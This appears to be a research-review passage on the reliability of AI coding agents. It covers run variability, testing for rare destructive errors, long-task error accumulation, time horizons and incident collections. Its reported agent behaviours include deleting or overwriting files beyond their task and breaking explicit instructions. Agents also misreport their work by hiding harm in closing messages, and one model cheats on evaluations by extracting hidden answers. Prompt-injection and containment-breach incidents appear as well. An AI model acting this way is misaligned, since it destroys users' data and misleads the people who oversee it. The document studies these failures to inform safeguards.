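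The agents tended to use similar types of action each time but in a different order. Raj, Krishna and colleagues (2026) study this difference in more detail in *Consistency as a Testable Property*, a working paper from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. Suppose an agent reads a file, edits it and then tests it in one run, but edits, reads and then tests in another. The two runs have the same *composition*, because each contains one action of each type, but their *order* differs. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two changes, so their order similarity is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33, on a scale from 0 to 1.

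Raj and colleagues tested two agents, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 mini and the open-source OpenHands with Kimi K2. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified and from tests of data processing and tool use. In one experiment, the agents had to fetch the problem report from a simulated issue tracker instead of reading it in the prompt:

| Agent | Composition similarity | Order similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Codex with GPT-5 mini | 0.97 | 0.58 |
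| OpenHands with Kimi K2 | 0.93 | 0.55 |

The two columns use different formulas, so 0.97 and 0.58 don't by themselves show that order is less stable. Raj and colleagues also changed the prompt or the environment in most of their comparisons. They ran each version three times, but their main results concern how well agents cope with changes, and are only indirect evidence of how agents behave when given identical prompts.

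On SWE-bench, most differences between runs came early, while the agents were still exploring. On the data-processing tasks, OpenHands' runs differed more towards the end. Late differences probably carry a greater risk of accidents, because an agent usually explores before it starts changing things.

The order of actions can decide whether a run is safe. Backing up a folder before deleting it preserves the files, but deleting it first loses them, even though the composition of the two runs is the same. These measures can also miss a dangerous action, since a coding agent may list files and delete them through the same command-line tool. Raj and colleagues acknowledge that future measures need to compare the content of commands as well as the tool.

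### How testing misses rare errors

Suppose an agent executes a destructive command in one run out of 10,000. A programmer who starts 20 runs a day, 250 days a year, has a 39% chance of seeing this happen at least once in a year.

The chance that a test finds the error is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the rate and n the number of independent runs:

| Test runs | Chance of finding the error |
|---|---|
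| 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 10% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

A developer who sees no destructive command in 100 runs has learned little. As a rule of thumb, if n runs produce no error, the error rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. For 100 runs this limit is 3%, which still allows up to 30,000 destructive commands in a million runs.

The table assumes that the error is random and can happen in any run. But a rate of one in 10,000 could also mean that one *task* in 10,000 triggers the error every time, for example because it involves an unusual folder. If a company tests 1,000 tasks 30 times each, it has a 95% chance of finding the random error but only about a 10% chance of finding the repeatable one. To improve its chance of finding repeatable errors, the company would have to test a wider variety of tasks, because repeating the same ones only helps find random errors.

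Testers can find rare errors in fewer runs by starting each test in a dangerous situation. Suppose an agent deletes the wrong folder only when it cleans up temporary files, and does so in 1% of cleanups. About 300 cleanup tests would then have a 95% chance of revealing the error. However, someone must suspect beforehand that cleanups are a problem.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that systematic testing with their measures could have revealed the weakness behind the Replit deletion before release. It might have if the agent often ignored instructions not to change anything, but testing would probably have missed a rare error. Five runs of each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, which have only about a 1% chance of catching an error that happens once in 10,000 runs. Nobody knows how often Replit's agent would have deleted the database in the same situation.

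Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately and leave it out of the overall reliability score, because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%. On the airline tasks, the newest models broke far fewer rules than the older ones. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### Removing the randomness

Developers who run a model on their own servers can now make its output repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab released its batch-invariant routines, and LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the server program SGLang built on them. In the lab's test, the routines increased the time to produce 1,000 short answers from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after an improvement. They also don't make output match across different types of chip, according to *Accelerating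 the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026). Yuan and colleagues instead calculate in FP32 and store the model in 16 bits to save memory, which makes differences rare but still possible.

Repeatability makes it much easier to test what caused an accident. If an error happens once in 10,000 runs, an investigator might have to repeat the task thousands of times to see it again. With a repeatable model and a full record of the prompt and tool results, the error should reappear on the first attempt.

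However, an agent that produces identical output can repeat the same mistake every time, as when all nine runs in the test with Evan's building manager contacted the moving company. Repeatability may also give a false sense of security, because the agent can still behave differently when a file name or one word of the request changes.

Setting the temperature to zero removes some errors. If the model gives "delete" a 1-in-10,000 chance at a certain step and a safe command a much higher one, the agent will never delete anything at that step. But if "delete" has a 60% chance, the agent will delete every time. A lower temperature also doesn't stop an agent from reaching a destructive command through a series of likely steps that all follow from one false belief.

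A lower temperature can make an agent solve fewer tasks. In one scaffold, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at a temperature of 1 and 20.4% at zero. For Devstral 2 in the same scaffold, the change made no significant difference. Neither Bjarnason and colleagues nor Rabanser and colleagues compared the number of destructive actions at different temperatures, so it is unclear whether a lower temperature makes agents safer.

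Variation can also help, because an agent that fails a task once may succeed on another attempt. DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks when given one attempt and 52.9% when given five, counting a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. To benefit from repeated attempts, a developer needs a way to recognize a successful one, such as software tests. The attempts must also run in a sandbox or on separate copies of the files, so that a failed one does no damage.

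Majority voting needs variation too, since three identical runs always cast the same vote.

A developer can keep variation between runs and still be able to repeat any one of them. Programs pick tokens at random using a generator that starts from a number called a *seed*, and the same seed produces the same sequence of random choices. If the model's probabilities are also exactly repeatable, the developer can use a different seed for each run, record it, and replay any run that goes wrong.

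## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent that rarely makes a mistake at any single step can still fail most long tasks, because every step is another chance to go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, and a single error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. Over 100 steps, an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 37% of its tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right completes about 90%. The first agent's chance of success falls below half at 69 steps and the second's at 693, so improving per-step accuracy by 0.9 percentage points allows tasks about ten times as long with the same chance of success.

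This model underestimates the success rate if agents notice and repair their errors, as Qi and colleagues often observed. The agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 67% of 100-step tasks instead of 37% if it repaired 60% of its errors. But the model overestimates the success rate if one error makes the next more likely, as in the DataTalks.Club case, where the cleanup of accidental duplicates deleted the live database.

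### Earlier errors in the prompt

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) tested whether models make more mistakes after they have already made some. It separated planning from *execution* (carrying out the planned steps) by giving the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed. The prompt contained a dictionary of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In every turn, the user named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

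The Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested answered without writing out any reasoning. Most got the first turn right almost every time, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half its runs by turn 15.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on, whereas the p^n model assumes it stays constant. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the language model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. An early error therefore didn't automatically make every later turn count as wrong.

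To find out why accuracy falls over a long task, researchers replaced a model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones and measured its accuracy at turn 100. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so the length of the prompt did some harm by itself. Adding wrong answers lowered accuracy further, an effect the researchers call *self-conditioning*. Very large models were almost unaffected by the length of the prompt, but wrong answers still made them less accurate. This may be because models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely.

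Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on resisted the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong, and their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. For models without reasoning, deleting the earlier turns helped, but telling them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

Reasoning probably protects agents less than this result suggests. A model can ignore its old totals because the words are still in the prompt and it can add up their numbers again. But an agent that wrote at step 4 that a folder exists may have no other evidence of it in its prompt. It then has to rely on the statement or check the disk.

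Sinha and colleagues also measured how many additions reasoning models could do in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 did 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Under the p^n model, GPT-5's result corresponds to one error in about 9,750 steps. However, a model can add numbers in any order, so the task is easier than one where each step depends on the last.

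### Losing track of a sliding puzzle

Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, had four models plan their own solutions to 50 random 8-puzzles without being able to run code. An 8-puzzle is a 3-by-3 grid with eight numbered tiles and one gap. The player slides tiles into the gap until the numbers are in order, which never requires more than 31 moves.

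GPT-5-Thinking did best and solved 30% of the puzzles on the first attempt when the prompt contained worked examples of a search method. It reached 68% when it also had up to three more attempts at each failed puzzle, with feedback on its errors and a hint about the length of the shortest solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only one puzzle on a first attempt, using the simplest of three prompts. Llama 3.1 8B never solved any.

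Gemini and Llama failed mainly because they lost track of the board and tried to move tiles that were not next to the gap. The prompt gave the starting position and the rules, so these were reasoning errors, but they produced the same kind of false belief that led agents to delete the wrong files.

In a second experiment, a program kept track of the board and listed the legal moves, and the model only had to choose one. No model solved any of the puzzles. GPT-5-Thinking returned to an earlier position in every trial, while GPT-5 mini usually wandered until it reached the limit of 50 moves. The test was harsh, because a trial ended as soon as a position recurred, but the only history the program gave the model was its previous move, so the model could not detect that it was about to repeat a position from ten moves earlier.

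Schepanowski and Ling also warn that models often presented wrong solutions as correct. Their simplest prompt asked only for a list of moves, which left little room to express doubt. But a more recent model, Opus 5.5, did something similar when it reported that cubes lying on a transparent lid were "verified" to be in the box.

The four models date from 2024 and 2025, so their success rates are weak evidence of how well the best models of late 2026 would do. An agent with a command line could also write a short program to solve the puzzle.

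### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures how well agents perform on longer tasks. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a *time horizon* as the length of task at which an agent should succeed with a given probability. Task length is the time a human expert needs, not the time the agent spends. An agent with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours.

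Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for METR's early results. An agent might have a constant *hazard rate*, meaning the same chance of failing in each minute of human work, provided it has not failed already. This is the p^n model with minutes instead of steps. The 50% horizon, T₅₀, is then a half-life like that of a radioactive substance, and the chance of success on a task of length t is

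success(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀)

Setting the left side to 0.8 and solving for t gives an 80% horizon of T₅₀ × ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or 0.322 × T₅₀. For GPT-5, METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, or 137 minutes. The half-life account therefore predicts an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, but tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figure as 25 minutes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced time horizons, reports that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, whereas a constant hazard would make them about three times shorter. Agents were therefore less reliable on short tasks than the half-life account implies.

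In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a *Weibull curve*, which adds a number k to the formula:

success(t) = 0.5^((t/T₅₀)^k)

With k = 1 this is the half-life account, and with k below 1 the hazard appears to fall as tasks get longer. Hamilton's estimates for AI agents were around 0.6. The table applies both versions to GPT-5:

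| Required success rate | Half-life account | Weibull curve, k = 0.6 | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 137 minutes | 137 minutes | 137 minutes |
| 80% | 44 minutes | 21 minutes | 25 minutes |
| 99% | 2 minutes | 7 seconds | none |

The last row matters most to anyone who wants to leave an agent alone with valuable files, but it is also the least certain. METR uses a third type of curve, which according to Ord fits slightly better than the Weibull but gives 99% horizons about 20 times as long. METR doesn't report 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

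### Whether agents become safer as they go

The falling hazard can appear even when the risk of failure stays constant within each task, so it does not necessarily mean that an agent is less likely to fail once it has got through the early part of a task. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Suppose half of all tasks are easy, with a 10% chance of failure in each hour of human work, and half are hard, with a 50% chance. The agent succeeds on 70% of one-hour tasks, 53% of two-hour tasks and 43% of three-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard and the agent still succeeded on 70% of one-hour tasks, it would succeed on 49% of two-hour tasks and 34% of three-hour tasks.

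Ruiqi Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if an agent's 80% horizon is less than a quarter of its 50% horizon, as GPT-5's is, METR's curve is compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. Repeated runs show that tasks differ a lot in difficulty. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

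Zhao also tested an assumption behind the half-life account, that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a task that lasts only an hour. The model started with a number and, at each step, multiplied it by one listed number and added another. The short version had 24 steps, and the long version had the same 24 followed by 24 more. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning on, got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. With gpt-oss-20b and lists twice as long, the difference was 31.5 percentage points.

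For Qwen3-8B, most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt rather than the request for more answers. In the 48-step version, it also failed much more often in the second half than in the first. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) reports that agents' chance of failing at the next step grows as they take more steps. These results contradict the idea that agents generally become safer as a task goes on. However, Zhao's arithmetic task is much simpler than real agent work, and both models are small.

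### METR's measurements in 2026

By early 2026, METR's tasks had become too easy for the best models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR now treats measurements above 16 hours on those tasks as unreliable. METR (2026) also found that its result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

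METR published an update with longer tasks on November 20. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that model capabilities relevant to AI R&D "are getting harder to measure". Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of feasible tasks doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Progress is weaker where success is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models also had to design AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful.

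If Astra's 50% horizon is a 40-hour working week, the half-life account gives an 80% horizon of 13 hours and a 99% horizon of 35 minutes. With k = 0.6, the 80% horizon shrinks to 6 hours and the 99% horizon to 2 minutes. An agent that can often finish a week's work may therefore still be too unreliable to do a short job unsupervised if an error would be serious.

Like pass^k, time horizons don't distinguish harmful failures from unfinished tasks, and an automatic check of the result can miss damage elsewhere on the computer. Longer horizons also encourage people to give agents longer tasks. If an agent's rate of destructive errors per step halves but its tasks have twice as many steps, the risk per task stays about the same.

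### Systematic and random error

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models fail in the same way each time or unpredictably. They split error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the difference between the average result and the right one. *Variance* measures how much individual results scatter around that average. Suppose a purchasing agent that should order 100 units orders 100 in half its runs and 120 in the other half. The average is 110, so the bias is 10 and its square is 100. Each run is 10 away from the average, so the variance is also 100. The total error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 200. Hägele and colleagues call variance divided by total error the *error-incoherence*, which is 0.5 here. It would be 0 if the agent ordered 110 every time, and 1 if it ordered 90 in half its runs and 110 in the other half.

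They applied versions of this measure to multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety, usually with at least 30 runs per question. For the programming tasks, they recorded which software tests each solution passed. The main models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family.

Randomness made up a larger share of the error on questions that led to longer reasoning, which were usually harder. Within a single question or task, Hägele and colleagues also found that longer runs were more random than shorter ones, though about equally successful on average. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. The random share of their errors fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, where the trend was noisy.

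A run may be long because the model made a mistake and had to search for a way to correct it, so a link between long reasoning and random errors doesn't show that the reasoning causes them. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose and the random share of errors fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their measure supports this only partly, because it is the share of total error that is random, not the amount of random error. If a better model reduces squared bias from 80 to 10 and variance from 20 to 10, the random share rises from 20% to 50%, although random error has halved. A rising share therefore does not mean that accidents are becoming more common.

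The measure also doesn't separate accidents from misalignment. An agent that emails the wrong Mike every time makes a systematic error without having a wrong goal. And an agent that does have a wrong goal could pursue it clumsily and get a different result each time.

For the multiple-choice tests of science and general knowledge, the researchers also changed the few-shot examples between runs, so the variance reflects both random sampling and sensitivity to the prompt. They acknowledge that bias is defined only where there is a known right answer, which rules out much open-ended work. They also note that their tasks had no badly chosen training goals, and they worry that bias from such goals could come to dominate as models improve.

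### Voting at every step

Random errors don't have to build up if a program can remove them at each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) showed this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Leading models working alone had failed beyond five or six disks, which need only 31 or 63 moves.

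Their system, MAKER, works as follows:

1. It asks a model for one move, with a prompt that contains only the information needed for that move.
2. It discards answers with warning signs, such as the wrong format, because a formatting error may indicate that the reasoning is wrong too.
3. It repeats the request until one answer is k votes ahead of every other answer.
4. It adds the winning move to the solution and passes the new position to the next request.

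If each vote is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the chance that the right answer wins is

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

For p = 0.99, a few extra votes make an enormous difference:

| Required lead, k | Error rate per move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | almost 0% |
| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | almost 0% |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
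| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 98.9% |

Requiring a lead of four votes takes only about four requests per move on average, because the votes rarely disagree. MAKER completed more than a million steps without an error, using relatively small models without extended reasoning. The short prompts also left out earlier mistakes, so self-conditioning had little chance to occur.

Voting only at the end is much less effective. An agent that gets 99% of steps right would complete 1,000 steps without an error in about one in 23,000 runs, so a vote among a few finished runs would almost never include a correct one. Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting on final answers only slightly increased the number of steps models could execute.

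The method requires someone to divide the task into small steps beforehand, and a short description must capture everything that matters for the next step. The program must also detect when two votes agree, which MAKER did by requiring exact matches. Agreement is easy to check for a move in a puzzle but harder for a paragraph or a piece of code.

For voting to work, the right answer must also be more likely than any single wrong one. If a model picks the wrong Mike 60% of the time, requiring a lead of four votes raises the error rate to about 84%.

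Hägele and colleagues note that an agent usually can't reset the world and try an action again, which makes it impractical to combine several complete attempts. MAKER avoids this problem by voting on each proposed move before making it, and a coding agent could also vote on a command before running it. But if nothing in the prompt shows that a folder is a junction, every vote will assume it is an ordinary folder, so the agent also needs a step that checks the folder directly.

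## What collections of incident reports show, and which safeguards address them

Individual accidents don't show which errors are common, but five studies from 2026 each examined many failures. For the ROGUE-AI project, described in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues collected news stories, company statements and security disclosures, then rebuilt many of the incidents as tests. Zhong, Liao and colleagues, in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, studied reports of damaged, deleted and leaked files. Al Hasan and Biswas, in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, searched complaints about coding agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report faults. The Agent Incident Registry by Kumar and colleagues also covers attacks that researchers demonstrated without harming anyone. Tang, Chen and colleagues, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analyzed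 recordings of ordinary coding sessions, including sessions in which nothing went wrong.

| Source | Period | Size | Who labeled it | Share with no attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | January 2025 to October 2026 | 199 incidents | Two AI models, with a third to settle disagreements | 45% of all incidents, 86% of those with real-world harm |
| Zhong and colleagues | February 2024 to March 2026 | 290 reports | Researchers and an AI agent, with the researchers reviewing its labels | Not given, but prompt injection played a part in 7% |
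| Al Hasan and Biswas | At least June 2025 to January 2026 | 547 complaints | People, after AI models had filtered the candidates | All, because the study covers only harm during normal use |
| Tang and colleagues | September 2024 to April 2026 | 20,574 sessions | GPT-5.4, with people checking samples | Not recorded |
| Kumar and colleagues | 2022 to September 2026 | 487 records | One person, with a second checking every record | 19% of all records, 47% of those with real-world harm |

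### Accidents and attacks

The share of incidents without an attacker depends heavily on what a study collects. Of Wang and colleagues' 199 incidents, 89 were attacks that researchers had demonstrated on products. In 82 of the 199, the agent followed untrusted instructions, as in prompt injection. In another 27, it took a drastic step that a person would normally have had to confirm, which the study calls *unchecked authority*. The agent went beyond its task in 27 (*goal overreach*) and acted on the wrong target in 25.

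Of the 72 incidents that harmed somebody, only 2 were prompt injections, while 23 involved a wrong target and 21 involved unchecked authority. No attacker was involved in 62 of the 72, but not all 62 were accidents, since the 72 include 10 breaches of containment, some of which were probably deliberate workarounds.

The registry's figure is lower, at 42%. It has 81 records in which a language-model agent or similar system took the harmful action itself and real harm resulted, and 34 of them involved no attacker. Part of the gap may be because the registry includes misuse, while Wang and colleagues left out agents whose owners were malicious. The two figures are too far apart to establish what share of harm is accidental. But by either figure, a company that defends its agents only against attackers will miss a lot of the harm, because an accident contains no planted instruction for such a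 defense to detect.

### Overwriting, deleting and carrying on

Agents damage files slightly more often by writing to them than by deleting them, though news coverage favors deletions. Zhong and colleagues examined the consequences in 207 reports of confirmed harm or demonstrated attacks. Harmful writes, such as replacing working code with placeholders or cutting a file to zero bytes, accounted for 44%, deletions for 39% and leaked secrets for 17%. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on.

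In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, it carried on as if nothing had happened. In 21% it recognized the damage and apologized, and in 11% it gave a false account, such as made-up recovery steps. Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of cases and later in 10%. In the rest they never noticed, typically because the harm was a silent leak of login details.

Wang and colleagues confirmed the pattern in tests where software checked the files and databases after each run to decide whether the agent had done harm, rather than relying on users' accounts. Gemini 3.5 Flash's closing message left out or denied the harm in 77 of 136 harmful runs, and GPT-5.6-luna's did so in 18 of 49, so a user who reads only the closing message would miss many accidents.

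Of the 547 complaints Al Hasan and Biswas studied, 134 involved destructive operations and 221 involved an agent breaking an explicit instruction. More than 65% arose while the agent was fixing a bug or setting up software, both of which require permission to change things. Some of the harm was financial. One agent set up a database costing $375 a month for 35 megabytes of data, and the developer found the mistake six months later, from a bill of about $2,400.

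### Errors in ordinary sessions

Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to or corrected something the agent had done. Agents most often broke a stated constraint (38%), misread what the developer wanted (27%) or misreported their own work (23%). *Operational errors*, such as malformed commands and wrong paths, made up only 2.87% of episodes, or about one per 44 sessions.

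In most of the 16,118 episodes, the developer lost only time and trust. About 8% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes, or one per 1,870 sessions, caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those 11, an agent rewrote a project's Git history and deleted unsaved work. In another, an agent finalized a software release without confirmation.

Small labeling errors could greatly change the figure of 11. In a comparison by Tang and colleagues, only 64% of GPT-5.4's severity labels matched those that two researchers had agreed on. If the model wrongly put one episode in 1,000 into the most serious group, it would add 16 false cases. The recordings also come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, so they are weak evidence about private company projects.

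Agents seldom corrected themselves in this study. Only 1,504 episodes had a visible resolution, and the agent fixed the problem unprompted in 2.99% of them, or 45 cases. For operational errors the figure was 20.21%, probably because the command line often prints an error message that the model can read. (The paper words this as a share of all operational errors, but that would be more than 90 cases, twice the total for every kind of error.)

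These percentages understate how often agents repair their mistakes, because an episode counts only if the developer stepped in. If an agent mistypes a path, reads the error message and tries again, the developer has no reason to comment. Qi and colleagues searched the logs directly for errors and found that agents repaired most of the errors that did not decide the outcome.

### Why complaints cannot give a rate

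Collections of complaints include the number of complaints about each agent but not the number of times people ran it, so readers can't calculate complaints per run from them alone. For example, if users filed 100 complaints about an agent that people ran a million times, and 10 about an agent that people ran 10,000 times, the second agent caused ten times as many complaints per run.

The number of complaints also depends on who makes their problems public. Kumar and colleagues note that companies with well-developed disclosure programs become more visible, and that people seldom report a safeguard that worked. Claude Code appears often in Al Hasan and Biswas's data, which they attribute to its popularity and busy complaint page. Growth over time is equally hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues found 13 incidents without an attacker in all of 2025 and 77 in the first ten months of 2026.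 Agents may have become more dangerous, but people also used them more and journalists paid more attention.

Individual reports contain mistakes as well. Wang and colleagues compared 253 records with the most detailed source they could find and corrected 76 of them. Another two contradicted their sources. In one, an AI agent had supposedly deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

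Tang and colleagues do know how many sessions they examined, so they can calculate how often developers complained. That rate is lower than the rate at which agents made mistakes.

### Whether variable output appears as a cause

None of the five studies has a category for output variability; their categories cover causes such as ignored instructions, wrong targets and lost context. The lack of a category is weak evidence against variability as a cause of accidents, because people who report accidents have usually seen only one run.

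Wang and colleagues' experiments are more informative. The researchers built 108 offline replications of 96 incidents, nearly all with a matching control that lacked only the hazard blamed for the harm. For example, running the project's software tests wipes the live database in the Replit replication, but in its control the tests use a temporary database. Five models ran every replication and control three times. The models caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of replication runs, compared with 0 to 1% of control runs.

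The researchers then repeated 15 of the replications at least 30 times with GPT-5.6-luna. Four caused harm every time, five never did, and six gave mixed results. In all 30 runs of one replication, the model deleted files through links to other folders, much like the script in the 614-junction case. It edited a wiki without approval in 12 of 30 runs. It never wiped the Replit database in 60 runs, although the five models together had done so in about half of their runs.

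In another experiment, Wang and colleagues took 208 harmful runs, returned to the first harmful step in each and had the same model choose again five times. They classed only 14 of the runs, or 7%, as slips that the model seldom repeated. Nine of the 14 came from DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

Most of these errors were therefore repeatable, and a perfectly consistent model would still have made them. However, the method favors repeatable errors, because three runs are too few to catch a rare one, and 51 of the 108 replications produced no harm in the main runs. Restarting at the harmful step also can't detect variation that led the agent there, because everything before that step stays fixed. Variability isn't the main explanation for the accidents that researchers can reproduce, but Google's claim that it might make accidents worse could still be true.

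### Limiting what the agent can reach

In *Focus on Agents*, Google recommends three controls against rogue actions. An agent should have only the permissions it needs, it should get the user's approval before changing the user's data or acting on their behalf, and the system should log the agent's actions, tool use and reasoning. These controls work equally well against random and repeatable errors, though they don't make a model's output less variable.

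Limiting permissions to what a task requires is known as *least privilege*. Google adds that the permissions should adapt to each request. Least privilege stops errors that go beyond the task, but not wrong choices within it. For example, an agent asked to "email Mike the budget file" needs only to read one folder and send one message. If it cannot change who has access to the folder, it cannot make the folder public by mistake, but it can still email the wrong Mike.

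Wang and colleagues tested limits of this kind, including restricted login details, lists of permitted actions and spending caps. With the limits in place, agents caused harm in 2 to 5% of runs, depending on the model. The limits were weaker when they recognized only one form of an action. When the researchers made the same harm possible in a slightly different way, agents caused it in 10 to 43% of runs. For example, one check blocked the pages that a website listed as off limits to automated programs. When the same data was on a page missing from the list, GPT-5.6-luna fetched it in all three runs.

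Coding agents often have a similar gap. In 77 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports, a rule covered the agent's built-in file tools but not its command line. An agent blocked from opening a file with the built-in tool could still print the file's contents with `cat`.

A sandbox closes this gap for everything outside its boundary, whatever command the agent uses. But more than half of the harm in Zhong and colleagues' reports stayed inside the project, where a sandbox usually lets the agent change files. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as building a program that needs files from outside the sandbox. When this happens, several coding agents offer to rerun the command without the sandbox, and repeated offers lead users to switch it off altogether.

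### Asking the user

Asking the user to confirm an action can stop any error that the user recognizes in time. In Wang and colleagues' tests, none of the 135 runs with confirmation caused harm. But the user was simulated and approved only actions that the task had asked for, so the tests did not cover people who are tired or who click "yes" just to get back to work.

Zhong and colleagues found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of the 290 reports. Some users turn on "YOLO mode", in which the agent runs without asking for approval, because they would otherwise face hundreds of requests in a session. One Cursor user switched off its delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

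In 31 reports, the approval request gave too little information for a user who read it to judge the action. A request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the user is approving whatever the script contains. A user asked to approve "send budget.xlsx to Mike" could not tell that the agent had picked the wrong Mike, but might notice if the request showed the recipient's full address and employer.

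A coding agent that literally followed Google's recommendation to seek approval for *any* action that alters the user's data would make many requests. If it asked only about actions that are hard to undo, people would get fewer requests and be more likely to read them. The agent would then need another safeguard for its routine edits.

Confirmation can also stop an agent from finishing its work. GPT-5.6-luna completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense. The other four models completed a larger share with confirmation than without. The two sets of tasks differed, so these figures are only a rough guide to how confirmation affects task completion.

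### Dry runs, real paths and warnings

A *dry run* lists what a command would do without doing it, as `terraform plan` does. It exposes errors of scale well, like the one in the 614-junction case, but is less useful if a wrong list looks plausible or if the files change before the real run. Somebody also has to compare the list with what they expected. Many commands, including `rm`, have no dry run.

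A program can make a more specific check by working out a target's real location just before deleting it. It replaces variables with their values, follows links and expands abbreviations, then compares the result with a list of protected folders. In one of Zhong and colleagues' reports, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`, but deleted the user's home folder instead because the command line reads an unquoted `~` as that folder. This check would have prevented that error and the deletions through `HOME` and junctions. The agent program should make the check rather than rely on the model to do it, since GPT-5.6-luna deleted files through links every time.

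The check does not help if the agent has the right location but is wrong about what is there. Apple's iCloud can store a file online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. Anthropic's Cowork agent once reorganized such files by copying the placeholders and deleting the originals. In Wang and colleagues' replication, Codex with GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 both made this mistake in all three of their runs. Comparing the copies with the originals may not help either, because a copied placeholder matches the original placeholder.

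Wang and colleagues also tried warning the agent about the danger, using replications in which each model usually caused harm. After every tool result, they added a warning that named the hazard and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database". Claude Sonnet 4.6 then caused harm in 1 of 40 runs. The other models also improved, but still caused harm in up to 62% of runs. Harm rates were between 83 and 98% with a neutral note of the same length, and between 67 and 80% with the rule repeated in the user's message. The warning reduces errors that come from not recognizing a danger, but someone has to know about the danger to write it.

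### Backups and logs

Backups can make an error much less harmful, but they don't prevent it. In Zhong and colleagues' reports with a known outcome, users recovered easily in 31% of cases, recovered with considerable effort in 29%, and permanently lost some or all of the data in 40%.

A backup has to be stored where the agent can't change it. Git is a weak substitute because it keeps a project's history in an ordinary folder that an agent can delete, and it doesn't track files the user has told it to ignore, which are often large or sensitive. A backup should also keep several older versions, because the newest copy may already contain the damage if the user notices it only weeks later. Backups can't recover work done since the last copy was made, or undo the leak of a password.

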